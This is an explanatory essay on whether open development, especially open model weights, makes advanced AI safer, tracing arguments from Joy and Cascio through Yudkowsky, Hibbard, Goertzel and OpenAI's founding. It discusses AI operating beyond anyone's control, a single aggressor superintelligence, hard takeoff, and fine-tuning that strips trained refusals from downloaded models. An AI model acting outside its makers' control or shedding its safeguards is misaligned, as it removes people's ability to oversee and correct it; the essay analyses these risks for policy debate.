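# Does open development make advanced technology safer? The case for an open source singularity and the case against

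## What openness means and which dangers it is meant to reduce

The open source singularity is the idea that the most powerful future technologies, above all artificial intelligence (AI) that exceeds human ability, will be safer if anyone can study, copy and improve them. The futurist Jamais Cascio called for an "open singularity" in 2004, and AI researchers and companies have argued for versions of the idea since. Critics answer that wide access to a dangerous technology also helps the people who would misuse it, and that open development may leave nobody able to slow down. Openness covers several separate decisions, although both sides often speak of it as one thing. A decision that makes one kind of disaster less likely can make another more likely.

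### Singularity, transformative AI and hard takeoff

The singularity is a predicted period in which machines smarter than people drive technological change faster than society can follow. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described the usual mechanism, in which a machine improves its own design, the improved machine is better at design, and the cycle speeds up. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge made the term popular. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth and expected it to result from the creation of entities with greater-than-human intelligence.

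Transformative AI is a broader concept. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI would meet his more detailed definition if, for example, it could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour. A system that greatly sped up science, or made mass surveillance cheap, might transform society while remaining poor at much else. Most of the arguments about openness therefore apply even if no singularity occurs.

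A hard takeoff is a jump from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI so fast that nobody has time to respond. The entry *AI takeoff* on the forum LessWrong gives minutes, days or months for a hard takeoff and years or decades for a soft one. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* summarises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scheme, which counts minutes to days as fast and decades to centuries as slow. Some critics would rather measure the interval by the work needed to make the systems safe than by time. Speed matters to the case for openness because outside help takes time. Volunteers who would find a flaw within a month may be too late if the system becomes far superhuman in a week, whereas over decades governments can react and developers can test each step before the next.

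### Kinds and degrees of openness

A developer can publish its source code, scientific results, training data, safety methods, its systems' abilities, or its plans and goals, and can publish some of these while withholding the rest. Bostrom (2017), who listed these options in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, called openness "a vector with multiple dimensions", each a matter of degree. He noted that even the most open laboratories of the time could have gone further, for instance by running webcams and microphones around the clock so that outsiders could follow research conversations and management meetings. His list does not include model weights, which are the subject of most of the current argument.

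A developer can be open about some parts of its work and closed about others, so calling it simply "open" or "closed" can mislead. Anthropic, for example, doesn't let outsiders download the weights of its Claude models, but it shares some of its safety research, including work with the firm AE Studio on training methods that might make other developers' open-weight models safer.

Weights are the numbers that set how strongly the parts of a neural network act on one another, and so determine what the model produces from a given input. A large model has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model performs well on its examples, whereas people write source code themselves. According to All Things Open, a site about open source software, source code gives explicit instructions, while training data influence a model through patterns.

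An outsider can learn less from open weights than from open source code. A programmer with a web browser's source code can look for the lines that cause a fault and rewrite them. Someone who downloads a model's weights can run the model, measure it and alter it, but the weights are numbers without an explanation, with no such lines to find. They still see more than a customer of a closed model, which outsiders can use only through its developer's service. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose developer supplies the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into units the model can process), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run it on any input. The user can then see the probability that the model gives to each possible continuation of a text. A closed model returns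 only finished text, after hidden steps that may involve several models.

Publishing a model's weights gives others the finished result of training, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model. Someone who has only the training code still has to find the data and pay for the computing. Releasing weights spreads a model's abilities more widely than it spreads understanding of those abilities.

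For this reason the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, does not consider public weights enough to make a model open source. Under the standard described in its *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), developers must also release the training code, and either the training data or a detailed account of how they built the data. People need these to fully use, study, modify and share the model. The Initiative's example is Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2. Researchers added new information to Olmo's training data and watched how the model memorised or forgot it, which required access to the data and to saved copies from different stages of training. Some critics want a stricter standard, because the Initiative accepts a description of the data in place of the data itself. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness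 in AI* (2026) reserves the term "fully open source" for releases that include everything needed to reproduce the model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, places the options for releasing a model on a scale of openness. The table uses this scale, with Olmo as the example of full openness.

| What the developer provides | What outsiders can do | Example |
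|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No direct use | Google's Flamingo |
| An application | Use the model through that application | Midjourney v7 |
| A programming interface | Send requests from their own software | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
| An interface that allows further training | Adapt the model without holding its weights | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Weights | Run and alter the model on their own computers | Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
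| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Study the training as well, within the licence | BLOOM |
| Weights, data and code, without limits | Study, change and share everything for any purpose | Ai2's Olmo |

Licences create further degrees of openness. Meta lets people download Llama but attaches restrictive conditions, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that developers often have little ability to enforce such terms. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) grades code and data separately from 1 (unavailable) to 5 (unrestricted), and the grades in between depend on the licence. It applies this scale to 40 language models.

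### What happens to a model after release

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on additional data, to suit it to a task such as legal drafting or to a language that the developer neglected. It can also remove some safeguards, the measures that keep a model from helping people cause harm. Some safeguards are in the weights, as trained refusals of dangerous requests, and a person who runs a downloaded copy can remove these by fine-tuning. Others, such as filters, monitoring and account bans, are part of the developer's service and do not apply to a downloaded copy.

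The developer also cannot take the copy back. A company that hosts a closed model can correct a flaw for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but, as Bengio and colleagues point out, cannot make people adopt it.

Keeping a model closed does not fully keep its abilities from others. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate a stronger model's outputs, and so gains part of its ability without seeing its weights. Thieves might also take the weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. Other developers catch up anyway. In cybersecurity, the UK AI Security Institute found open-weight models only a few months behind the leading ones, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* (2026).

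### Three dangers

Misuse is deliberate harm by people, such as a cyberattack or a biological attack planned with a model's help. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) describes how Anthropic discovered that people had used Claude in ways that could support developing biological weapons. The company banned and reported accounts. It could see the misuse partly because Claude runs on a system it oversees.

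AI that its makers cannot control is dangerous even if nobody intends harm. Bostrom uses the term "control problem" for the task of designing AI systems that do what their designers intend. In the worst failures, AI systems would operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it.

Concentrated power is a danger even when the AI works exactly as its makers intend. A company, a government or a few individuals might gain a decisive advantage and use it for themselves. Bostrom treats this as part of the wider political problem of how to ensure that whoever AI empowers uses it for the common good.

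People who worry about concentrated power disagree about who poses the greatest danger. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other organisations warned in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), against leaving critical technology to a few providers of closed models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026). He worries most about authoritarian governments, and thinks that danger doesn't depend on whether their models have open weights, because the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for an army.

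### How one release can cut both ways

Suppose several laboratories are close to building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people in nearly every field, and the leader publishes its algorithms and source code. Bostrom argues that rivals would then catch up, and the laboratories would differ mainly in computing power and data. A small group would be less likely to capture the benefits, which would reduce the danger from concentrated power.

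The leader has also given up its head start. If a control mechanism takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system works, or makes the AI slower, a laboratory that adds it may lose the lead to a less careful one. This raises the danger of uncontrolled AI. Misuse could also become more likely. Bostrom imagines that biotechnology one day makes a devastating organism cheap to engineer and ruinously expensive to defend against. The chance that somebody releases it then grows with the number of independent actors who have the technology.

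Other kinds of openness have different drawbacks. Bostrom supports sharing safety methods almost without reservation, provided that it does not reveal too much else. He generally welcomes openness about goals too, because rivals who expect to benefit from one another's success have less reason to cut corners. Publishing what AI systems can do would help society prepare, though it might also intensify the race. The dangers of openness also depend heavily on how capable the system is. Amodei, who doubts that openness makes powerful models safer, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

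### Four claims for openness

Advocates make four claims, often together, and all four appear in some form in the letter that Nvidia and its allies signed. Each claim needs separate evidence. Fast bug fixes in an open source web server support a claim about the scrutiny of code, but they are not evidence about whether publishing a virus's genome helps vaccine makers more than terrorists.

The scrutiny claim is that when more people examine a system, they find and fix more of its faults. Researchers can test this by comparing how many serious faults people find in open and closed software of similar size and use, how soon they find them, and how long users wait for protection. AI models need separate tests because nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads code. These tests would show whether outsiders who have the weights find flaws that outsiders with only a chat window miss, and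 whether anyone can then fix those flaws.

The defence claim is that wide access to a dangerous technology helps defenders more than attackers. Whether it holds depends on the offence-defence balance, or how much easier or cheaper a technology makes attack compared with defence. This balance may differ between computer security and biology. Relevant evidence includes records of real attacks, the history of fields that published dangerous findings, and uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without an AI model. The quantity to estimate is marginal risk, the danger that a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. Bengio and colleagues warn that many releases, each adding an acceptably small risk, can together add a large one.

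The power claim is that openness stops a small group from controlling a decisive technology or abusing it unseen. Testing the part about control means finding out who can afford to train and run advanced models once the weights are public, and whether the leaders' advantage shrinks. Races that have not yet happened can only be studied with mathematical models. The part about unseen abuse can be tested against case histories in which published material did or did not let outsiders catch wrongdoing. The kind of openness is crucial here, because outsiders cannot learn from published weights what a company or government does with its own copy.

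The participation claim is that openness lets many people shape a technology, so that it serves more interests. Studies of who adapts open models, and for whom, can test part of this claim. For example, a model that volunteers have fine-tuned for a minority language would be evidence for it. It is harder to establish whether such contributors influence the systems that most people use or only their own copies. Download counts don't show this, because they measure how much a technology is used and not who influences its development.

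## The first calls for an open singularity, 2004 to 2012

The case for an open singularity began as a reply to Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In an April 2000 essay in the magazine *Wired*, Joy proposed strict control of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building machines and materials molecule by molecule) because he feared they could end the human species. Jamais Cascio debated him that month and published a full answer four years later. Over the next eight years several other writers made the case for openness in AI. Most doubted that anyone could stop the technology, but they disagreed about whether governments should regulate it.

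### Joy's proposal to give up dangerous knowledge

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) compared the new technologies with twentieth-century weapons. A nuclear bomb required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons tended to require large programmes. Joy expected that people would need only knowledge to misuse the new technologies, so small groups or even individuals could cause a catastrophe. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Self-replication made the danger worse, because an engineered organism or a microscopic robot could keep copying itself, whereas a bomb explodes only once.

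Joy considered technical defences and rejected them. The nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler had proposed a shield of tiny machines that would act as an immune system for all life on Earth. Joy objected that the shield might attack the living things it protected, as the immune system does in some diseases. He thought shields against genetic engineering and robotics would also come too late, and that their side effects would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves.

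That left what Joy called relinquishment, which meant that people would stop developing the most dangerous technologies and pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. Creating the weapons took enormous effort, but others could then have copied them easily, so the country was safer without them. To enforce relinquishment, Joy wanted verification like that for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, and scientists who would report violations even at great personal sacrifice.

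He expected companies to resist, because most of the work was commercial and verification would expose their secrets. The plan needed some openness too, because inspectors would have to see what a laboratory was doing to confirm that it had given something up, but they wouldn't have to publish what they saw.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, took a middle position. He replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that the technologies were inevitable and that society should guide them with ethical rules and responsible oversight.

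### Cascio's case for wide access

In *Open the Future*, Cascio (2004) recalled a debate in which Joy called for a top-down international regime and drew parallels with nuclear weapons. Cascio argued that such a regime would make the world more dangerous, because attempts to control powerful technologies drive the work underground, into secretive government agencies, political movements and global corporations that act without public oversight. He cited the US National Security Agency, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, the agricultural company Monsanto, and secret laboratories that made biological weapons in defiance of treaties.

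These examples show that some groups evade bans, but not that bans make matters worse. A ban that leaves a few hidden laboratories running may still slow the technology down and reduce the number of people who can use it. To compare the two policies, one would also need to know what the same groups would have done with free access to everyone else's results.

Cascio next argued that people who want to do harm would get the technology however hard governments tried to restrict it, because even moderately sophisticated groups could now do advanced work. He may have been right that they would get it eventually, but a restriction still has some value if it delays attackers by ten years or leaves two capable groups instead of two hundred.

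His main argument was an early form of the defence claim. He reasoned that if the dangerous uses of a technology depend on knowledge, the defences against them do too. Wide access would therefore produce millions of people who understood the danger and were ready to detect it and respond. He admitted that terrorists and dictators would exploit what others published, but pointed out that they already built weapons under the old restrictions.

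Cascio reasoned from the example of computer viruses, which spread even though most people know nothing about how software works. That ignorance gives power to the few who do know, and it lets companies deny that their products have defects. Publishing the source code might help a few people write new viruses, but it would also let many users find and repair the flaws. He expected the same in biotechnology, where he thought a worldwide crowd of researchers and volunteers, some lending only their home computers, would find defences faster than a bureaucracy afraid of blame.

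He supported this with the record of open source software. He wrote that volunteers who want their programs to be secure do "a demonstrably better job" than company programmers who worry about market share, liability and trade secrets, but he gave no measurements. The comparison with biology is also incomplete, because a programmer can send a repair to millions of computers at almost no cost, whereas a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to people one at a time. Having more people look for a biological threat might reveal it sooner and still leave the population unprotected for months.

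Cascio made a version of the power claim as well. When people around the world can read the plans for a technology, he argued, its makers will find it harder to hide its implications or exaggerate its promise, and monopolies are less likely to form. He did not expect a fully open world soon, and he proposed five steps towards it:

- Governments should lift the restrictions that they had placed on academic publication after the attacks of September 2001.
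- Public institutions should use open source software, above all for electronic voting.
- Research that the public pays for should belong to the public.
- Copyright and patent law should reward inventors and stop giving companies windfalls long after the inventors have died.
- The developers of powerful technologies should open their research.

He called the last step the critical one. The middle three steps would make public life more open but have little to do with dangerous knowledge, so someone could support all three and still agree with Joy on the main issue.

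Cascio also believed that rivalry between states was the main force behind a singularity. He thought no government would let an opponent gain a decisive lead, whatever treaties it had signed, so international agreements to prevent a singularity would fail. He compared the fear of a "singularity gap" to the fear of a missile gap that drove the early nuclear arms race.

This premise is a problem for his own remedy. A government that breaks a ban because it fears falling behind has the same reason to keep its discoveries secret. It can read everything open projects publish, add its own unpublished work and stay ahead. Some later defenders of openness replied that sharing requires sacrifice and therefore shows who can be trusted, so a secretive group would lose everyone else's help. Losing that help might restrain a small laboratory, but a large state can pay for its own research.

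### The objection from numbers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had already given a reason to doubt that many independent owners of a powerful technology could coexist safely. The institute, founded in 2000, studied how to build "Friendly AI", meaning superhuman AI that would benefit people. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) imagined a solar system in which each new superhuman AI founds its own independent society. Even if most were peaceful, a single aggressor could start a war. Yudkowsky compared this risk to turning over playing cards, where the ace of spades is certain to come up eventually.

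If each builder has the same independent chance, *p*, of producing an aggressor that nobody can stop, the chance that at least one of *n* builders does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1 per cent, the total risk is 1 per cent with one builder, about 10 per cent with ten and about 63 per cent with a hundred. Publishing a design increases the number of builders. It may also lower *p*, if outsiders find faults in the design, but with a hundred builders *p* would have to fall to about 0.01 per cent to bring the total risk back to 1 per cent.

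The calculation assumes that the aggressor can defeat everyone else. Yudkowsky thought that weapons had considerably outpaced defences during the twentieth century, but that either might have the advantage at the limits of technology. Strong defences would also create a moral problem, because a cruel ruler could torture a whole society without outsiders being able to intervene. He thought the likely solution was a single AI that would prevent coercion throughout the solar system. Such an AI would concentrate power more completely than anything Cascio had warned against, and would be safe only if it really was friendly.

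Other critics in the same circle later pointed out that people can run published code as well as read it. A closed team with a nearly finished AI decides for itself whether its safety measures are good enough. After publication, everyone with enough computing power decides separately, and the most impatient of them may make the choice for everyone by running the AI first.

Defenders answered that if the leaders of an open source project behave badly, people can "fork" it, which means copying the code and continuing under new management. Forking protects people who depend on the software, but it doesn't stop somebody else from running a harmful AI. A compromise would let a few trusted reviewers read the code in a controlled place. This would keep some of the benefit of outside scrutiny, though showing the AI even to reviewers might attract spies and thieves.

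### Would open source be faster?

A short blog essay, *The Open Source Singularity* (2005), gives another reason to expect an open singularity, which is that it might come first. The essay treats a singularity as a feedback loop in which a technology helps people improve it. Anyone can modify open source software, combine it with other open programs and pass it on, so improvements should accumulate faster than in proprietary software, which only the owner can change. The essay concedes that companies have more money, but argues that money should matter less as better tools make each improvement cheaper.

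The essay argues that a proprietary singularity would probably happen inside one company and give it enormous wealth and power, whereas an open one would benefit everyone with a computer and a broadband connection. It says there will be only one singularity, so whichever kind arrives first will decide the outcome. It advises people who want an open singularity to write ordinary tools that help other programmers, such as the web framework Ruby on Rails, before they attempt ambitious AI projects.

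Yudkowsky had once held a similar view. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed an open source architecture for a "seed AI", a program less capable than a person at first but able to redesign itself. He feared that a war fought with nanotechnology would wipe out humanity, so he wanted superhuman AI to arrive first, by 2010 and preferably by 2005. He thought a private effort would probably be too slow, whereas open source would bring in volunteers to write and test the code, and their ideas would be as useful as their labour.

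He soon changed his mind. A note that he added to the plan explained that a seed AI might need fewer resources than he had thought, and that the Singularity Institute now intended to rely on a private research team. Yudkowsky (2001), in a reply on a mailing list, gave three practical reasons why general AI did not suit open source:

- Open source works best when developers already understand what they are building. Linux, for example, was not the first operating system of its type.
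- Volunteers rarely join until a program does something impressive, and an AI might need a great deal of code before it did anything at all.
- Scattered volunteers work in loose coordination, whereas the early stages of an AI would need a very close team.

Later that day Yudkowsky added that outsiders might still work on parts that the team could separate and define clearly. These reasons, none of which concerned danger, count against the claim that open projects will be fastest. They also count against the participation claim, since a volunteer who cannot contribute to a system's core has little influence over it.

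Later developments have weakened the 2005 essay's argument about money, because training a leading AI model is now so expensive that resources matter more than they did then. The essay acknowledges that companies can also use open source software in their own products, and suggests writing tools that help open projects more than proprietary ones. Without such tools, volunteers may speed up their closed competitors as much as their own projects.

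In both arguments, speed helps because something worse might otherwise happen first. In Yudkowsky's plan it is a nanotechnological war, and in the 2005 essay it is a corporate singularity. Neither gives a reason to think that AI is safer when it arrives sooner, so even if open source were fastest, that would not show it was safe. If the main danger is an AI that its makers cannot control, speed does harm because it leaves less time for outside scrutiny. The case for speed therefore conflicts with the claim that outside scrutiny makes AI safer.

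### EURISKO and the cost of secrecy

By 2009 Yudkowsky was also objecting to openness on safety grounds. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a LessWrong discussion, began with a proposal to write an open source version of EURISKO, a program the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the early 1980s. EURISKO could modify its own rules, and it reportedly helped win a wargame championship and designed good electronic circuits. Yudkowsky wrote that he was glad Lenat had never released the code.

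He thought safe self-improvement requires a precise theory of how an AI changes itself, but EURISKO improved itself by trial and error. He worried that people would keep making such programs slightly more impressive when nobody knew how many steps lay between an interesting program and a catastrophe. He did not claim that EURISKO itself would have become dangerous.

One participant replied that secrecy was no solution, because a rogue might outsmart mainstream researchers. The participant thought it better to keep well-meaning people equally well informed, so that they could build their own AI as a countermeasure. Cascio's argument about defence makes the same claim, which depends on the defenders finishing their AI in time.

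The person who made the proposal had also pointed out that nobody had reproduced Lenat's results in nearly thirty years, so nobody outside his project could be sure that EURISKO worked as he reported. Withholding the code may have kept a dangerous method from imitators, but it also prevented other researchers from finding out whether the method was dangerous.

### Cascio's minimum and his preference

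Cascio presented his case at the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's conference, in San Francisco in September 2007. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank, announced the talk under the title *Jamais Argues for an Open Source Singularity* (2007).

In the text of the talk, which IEET also published, Cascio argued that software always reflects the choices and biases of the people who make it. Sometimes the bias is deliberate, as when an operating system favours one company's programs, but more often the programmers do not notice it because their choices seem obviously right to them. The first superhuman AI would carry such biases too. He thought people already knew better than to trust computers completely, so the real risk was that they would be unable to see what the bias was. If the makers of an AI promised that it would serve everyone's best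 interests, outsiders could not check whether the makers shared their understanding of "best interests".

At a minimum, Cascio wanted to widen the discussion beyond "a self-selected group of technologists and philosophers". He argued that everyone had a stake in a singularity because it would affect everyone, and that developers had to bring in other interests early because they could not add democracy at the end. He admitted that he did not know how to do this. He preferred to go further and release the software itself, so that millions of people could look for flaws and help to shape it. He accepted that this carried risks, but argued that open access makes such dangers easier to manage, citing the response to SARS among other examples.

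The claim for public participation is much easier to defend when it is separated from the claim for open code. Public debate about what an AI should do requires openness about plans and goals, which doesn't give an attacker a working system. A government could hold hearings and a company could publish the aims of its training without releasing any code. Someone who accepts every objection to open source AI can still support Cascio's minimum.

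The preference also depends on how much people can learn from source code. Cascio himself noted that evolutionary algorithms, which generate many variants of a program and keep the best, can produce software whose workings people cannot understand. Humans still choose the goal and the selection method. To detect bias in such a system, outsiders would need to know those choices and test the finished product. They would learn much less from reading its code, and the same is true of reading a modern AI model's weights.

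### Hibbard: AI designers as humanity's agents

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, gave the power claim a firmer basis in 2008. *Open Source AI* starts from the relation between agents and the people they represent. Legislators and company directors make decisions for others and may put their own interests first. The main protection is transparency, which lets people see what their agents decide and in what circumstances. Hibbard argued that because superhuman AI will affect everyone, its designers and the people who control the money for it are humanity's agents, whether they like it or not, and that the stakes will make corruption very tempting. He concluded that law and public opinion should recognise these agents' duty to humanity, which includes publishing the design.

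The last step is weaker than the rest. If the aim is to prevent corruption, a trusted body with full access might serve as well as public release. Shareholders can read a company's accounts without receiving its trade secrets, and inspectors can examine a reactor for the public without publishing its plans. An advocate of openness might fairly ask who could trust such a body, but Hibbard does not answer that question in his account of agents.

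Hibbard had a separate argument for letting everyone see the design. Yudkowsky hoped to prove mathematically that an AI would remain friendly as it improved itself. The AI researcher Shane Legg had offered a proof that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world, and Yudkowsky replied that he only wanted to prove something about its intentions. Hibbard thought this distinction failed because an AI's intentions have to be held in physical machinery, so guaranteeing them would also require a guarantee about the physical world.

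Hibbard argued that if no proof is possible, the best alternative is for as many intelligent people as possible to look for flaws. He thought publication would help even if a proof is possible, because mathematicians often find mistakes in one another's proofs and a large community could check that the real design meets the conditions the proof assumes. He also expected openness to reassure the public that they and the experts they trusted had a part in the decision.

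Unlike Cascio and Joy, Hibbard wanted both open designs and strong government regulation of the people who built them. His *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) had attacked Yudkowsky for trusting researchers' good intentions. Yudkowsky had predicted that any AI regulations from the US Congress would be unworkable, and he expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to solve the safety problem.

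Hibbard replied that organisations would choose the goals of the most powerful AIs. A corporation would give its AI the goal of profit, and a government would pursue political and military power. Such systems would run on five-billion-dollar computers, beyond the reach of any researcher with a desktop machine. Yudkowsky then challenged him to name one enforceable regulation that would improve the chances of a safe singularity. In an email of 29 May, Hibbard (2003) answered that he was sure there was a danger without regulation but did not claim to know every detail of the solution. He also drafted a regulation at the institute's request.

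His remark about computers weakens the claim about power he made five years later. If only wealthy organisations can run the strongest systems, publishing the design will not put ordinary people on equal terms with them. Publishing it may still expose a corrupt goal, if the organisation actually runs the version it published.

#### Malicious builders, hard takeoff and weapons

Hibbard accepted that open source AI might help malicious or incompetent people build harmful systems. He answered that benign and competent people should win the competition, and that their AIs should then prevent harmful ones. He thought this likely because liberal democracies led the world in science and technology. His argument requires the benign builders to win early and keep their lead, but publishing their work gives it to all their competitors.

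A hard takeoff would leave no time for such a response. Hibbard expected progress up to human-level AI to be gradual. People would live with household robots and talking computers for years and begin to demand political action. He thought there might be a further interval of years or decades after human-level AI, because a mind needs time to learn from experience in the world. He expected democratic governments to win a race based on an open design during that interval, because they had more technological resources than any other institution. Private companies have since built the leading AI models, and it is uncertain whether governments could overtake them.

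Hibbard conceded that secrecy about nuclear and biological weapons had arguably benefited humanity, but he gave two reasons why AI is different. First, the weapons are useful only for killing, and an elite that used them would destroy productive capacity and lose its legitimacy, so it has an incentive not to use them. An elite that used AI selfishly would become richer and stronger. Second, AI can help its owner prevent others from developing AI, which is much less true of the weapons.

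The first reason applies well to a self-interested government, but much less to a terrorist who wants destruction for its own sake. The second reason makes the first successful builder far more important. If that builder is selfish, a published design might let others catch up in time. But if the design helped that builder finish first, nobody may be able to undo the mistake.

Hibbard also drew on his own experience. He had written an open source system for three-dimensional visualisation in 1989, and none of his fears about releasing it came true. Users were generous and helpful, whereas a proprietary system in his department caused mistrust. He called this evidence anecdotal. It bears on how open communities behave, but much less on misuse, because a malicious person has little use for visualisation software.

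### Goertzel, Pitt and OpenCog

Ben Goertzel argued for open AI and also tried to build it. He worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with a broad range of abilities like a person's, and in 2008 he co-founded OpenCog, an open source AGI project that the Singularity Institute helped fund. In a 2010 essay that IEET published, Goertzel recalled that this support had been essential at the start and had shrunk after a change of leadership. By 2012 the Singularity Institute preferred closed development.

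The essay explains why the two sides had drifted apart. Goertzel rejected what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", that anyone who built advanced AGI without something like a proof of safety would very probably end the human race. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after an AGI had clearly shown the intelligence of a very bright person, and he expected fairly gradual progress up to that point. He was much more worried that "nasty humans" would use early AGI systems for mass destruction. Publishing the code of early systems makes that kind of misuse easier.

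In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) wrote that their intuition was that open development is probably safer, but they declined to argue this rigorously and acknowledged reasonable arguments on the other side. They thought it impossible to weigh the risks exactly, because nobody understands how open knowledge about technology spreads through society.

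Their first reason was distrust of elite groups that claim to know what is best for everyone, however good the members are. Outsiders may take over such a group by force, its leaders may become corrupt, or a member may defect with its secrets. They also expected outside critics to find flaws that a closed team would miss, and cited the programmers' saying that enough eyes make every bug shallow. The point about defectors is stronger than it may appear, because a closed project's work can also be misused, and if somebody steals it, the public has had no chance to examine it.

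Goertzel and Pitt noted that many terrorist groups exist and that information about many dangerous technologies is already public, yet these groups make little use of it. They suggested that people who join such groups can seldom turn published research into working technology, but admitted that they could not estimate the size of this effect. The effect may also change over time, because if these groups mainly lack skill, an AI that supplies engineering skill would remove the obstacle that made open knowledge relatively safe.

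They considered bans impractical both before and after what they called an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that convinces the public that human-level AI is near. Before it, officials would not know what to prohibit. A workshop of about a dozen experts had failed to agree on tests that separate progress towards AGI from ordinary AI. After it, the benefits would be so obvious that some countries would refuse to give them up. Countries could also hide violations more easily than they could hide a nuclear test, which others can detect from far away. A failed ban might therefore put countries that cared less about ethics in the lead.

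Most of their nine proposals concern how to design and teach an AGI, and a closed project could adopt many of them. One depends on a community of AGIs with similar ethics, in which the others could correct any member that went wrong. The authors conceded that this would fail if one member improved itself very quickly and left the others powerless.

Their paper also contains an unintended example of how openness can go wrong. They imagined an "AGI Nanny", an AI that would watch over humanity and block dangerous technologies until people understood them better. They then noted that one team might be building the Nanny while another used a copy of the same code to rush to create a self-improving AGI.

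Their last recommendation was to develop AGI "sooner not later". They argued that because computers and programming tools keep improving, the same ideas would advance more slowly then than ten years later. Starting early would give researchers time to study the ethics of simple systems before powerful ones became easy to build. This is a more careful case for haste than the one in the 2005 essay, because the early start is meant to slow later progress. But it assumes that early work does not speed up later work, and published early work is especially likely to do so.

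A reader in a LessWrong thread about the paper found the criticism of bans convincing but thought the overall approach would fail in a hard takeoff, or if there were a large "hardware overhang", where the world already has far more computing power than the first AGI needs and the system can suddenly expand. Another reader noted that Goertzel, who was building an AGI, would benefit if people followed the advice to hurry. That conflict of interest is a reason to look for independent evidence for the argument.

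### Premises that evidence can test

Some premises in these texts are moral. No measurement could show whether AI designers owe the public the duties of an agent, or whether everyone affected by a technology should have a say in it. Many other premises are factual claims, supported mostly by examples or personal experience.

| Premise | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| Bans drive dangerous work underground | How much secret work continued after past bans, and how fast it advanced |
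| Attackers will get the technology anyway | How long restrictions delayed hostile groups, and how many groups never succeeded |
| Volunteers make more secure software than companies do | Flaws and repair times in comparable open and closed programs |
| Defenders mainly lack knowledge | Cases in which they had the knowledge, and how long protection then took to reach people |
| Terrorists seldom master advanced technology | Records of attempted attacks, and uplift studies with novices |
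| Open projects advance faster than closed ones | The capability lag, meaning the months by which open-weight models trail the best closed models |

Two of these premises could be true without supporting the arguments that rest on them. Attackers may eventually get a restricted technology, but the restrictions could still save many lives in the meantime. Volunteers may find more flaws than a company does and still leave users exposed because nobody installs the fixes. A useful test therefore has to measure how long events are delayed and how many people are affected, as well as whether the events happen.

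The speed of a takeoff is harder to test than anything in the table. Hibbard's and Goertzel's arguments both relied on gradual progress, and researchers can measure how quickly AI has improved so far. Steady progress up to human level would support their forecast for that period, but would not rule out the sudden jump afterwards that their critics feared.

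## Later advocates of open AI and how the case changed, 2015 to 2026

The disagreement about takeoff speed returned in December 2015, when Sam Altman, Elon Musk and a group of researchers founded OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory that intended to publish its work. Unlike Cascio and Hibbard, who had argued for open AI from outside the leading laboratories, OpenAI became one of them. It later stopped publishing its strongest models. Meta took up the cause after OpenAI but attached conditions to the models it released. By 2026 the public argument was mostly about whether companies should let people download finished models, much less than Cascio had asked for.

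### OpenAI's founding argument

Altman suggested the project to Musk in May 2015. He thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and he wanted someone other than Google to do it first. In June he proposed using the first general AI for "individual empowerment", because a future in which many people held the technology seemed safest to him. These messages became public through a later lawsuit and appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

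According to an account quoted in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023), the founders discussed whether a few AI systems controlled by big corporations would be safer than many independent ones, and concluded that many competing systems would keep one another in check. Musk therefore wanted outsiders to be able to build on OpenAI's source code. When the journalist Steven Levy asked whether this would also help a "Dr. Evil", Altman replied that most people are good and together contain the bad ones. He expected many AIs to contain bad ones in the same way, but thought nothing could counteract a single dominant AI that failed or fell into the wrong hands.

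This answer combines the defence claim with the power claim. It works only if defence is about as easy as attack and the many AIs are about equally strong. OpenAI's Greg Brockman acknowledged the second condition when he explained the idea to *Wired* in March 2016. Publishing code doesn't make AIs equally strong, as Hibbard's remarks about expensive computers had already implied.

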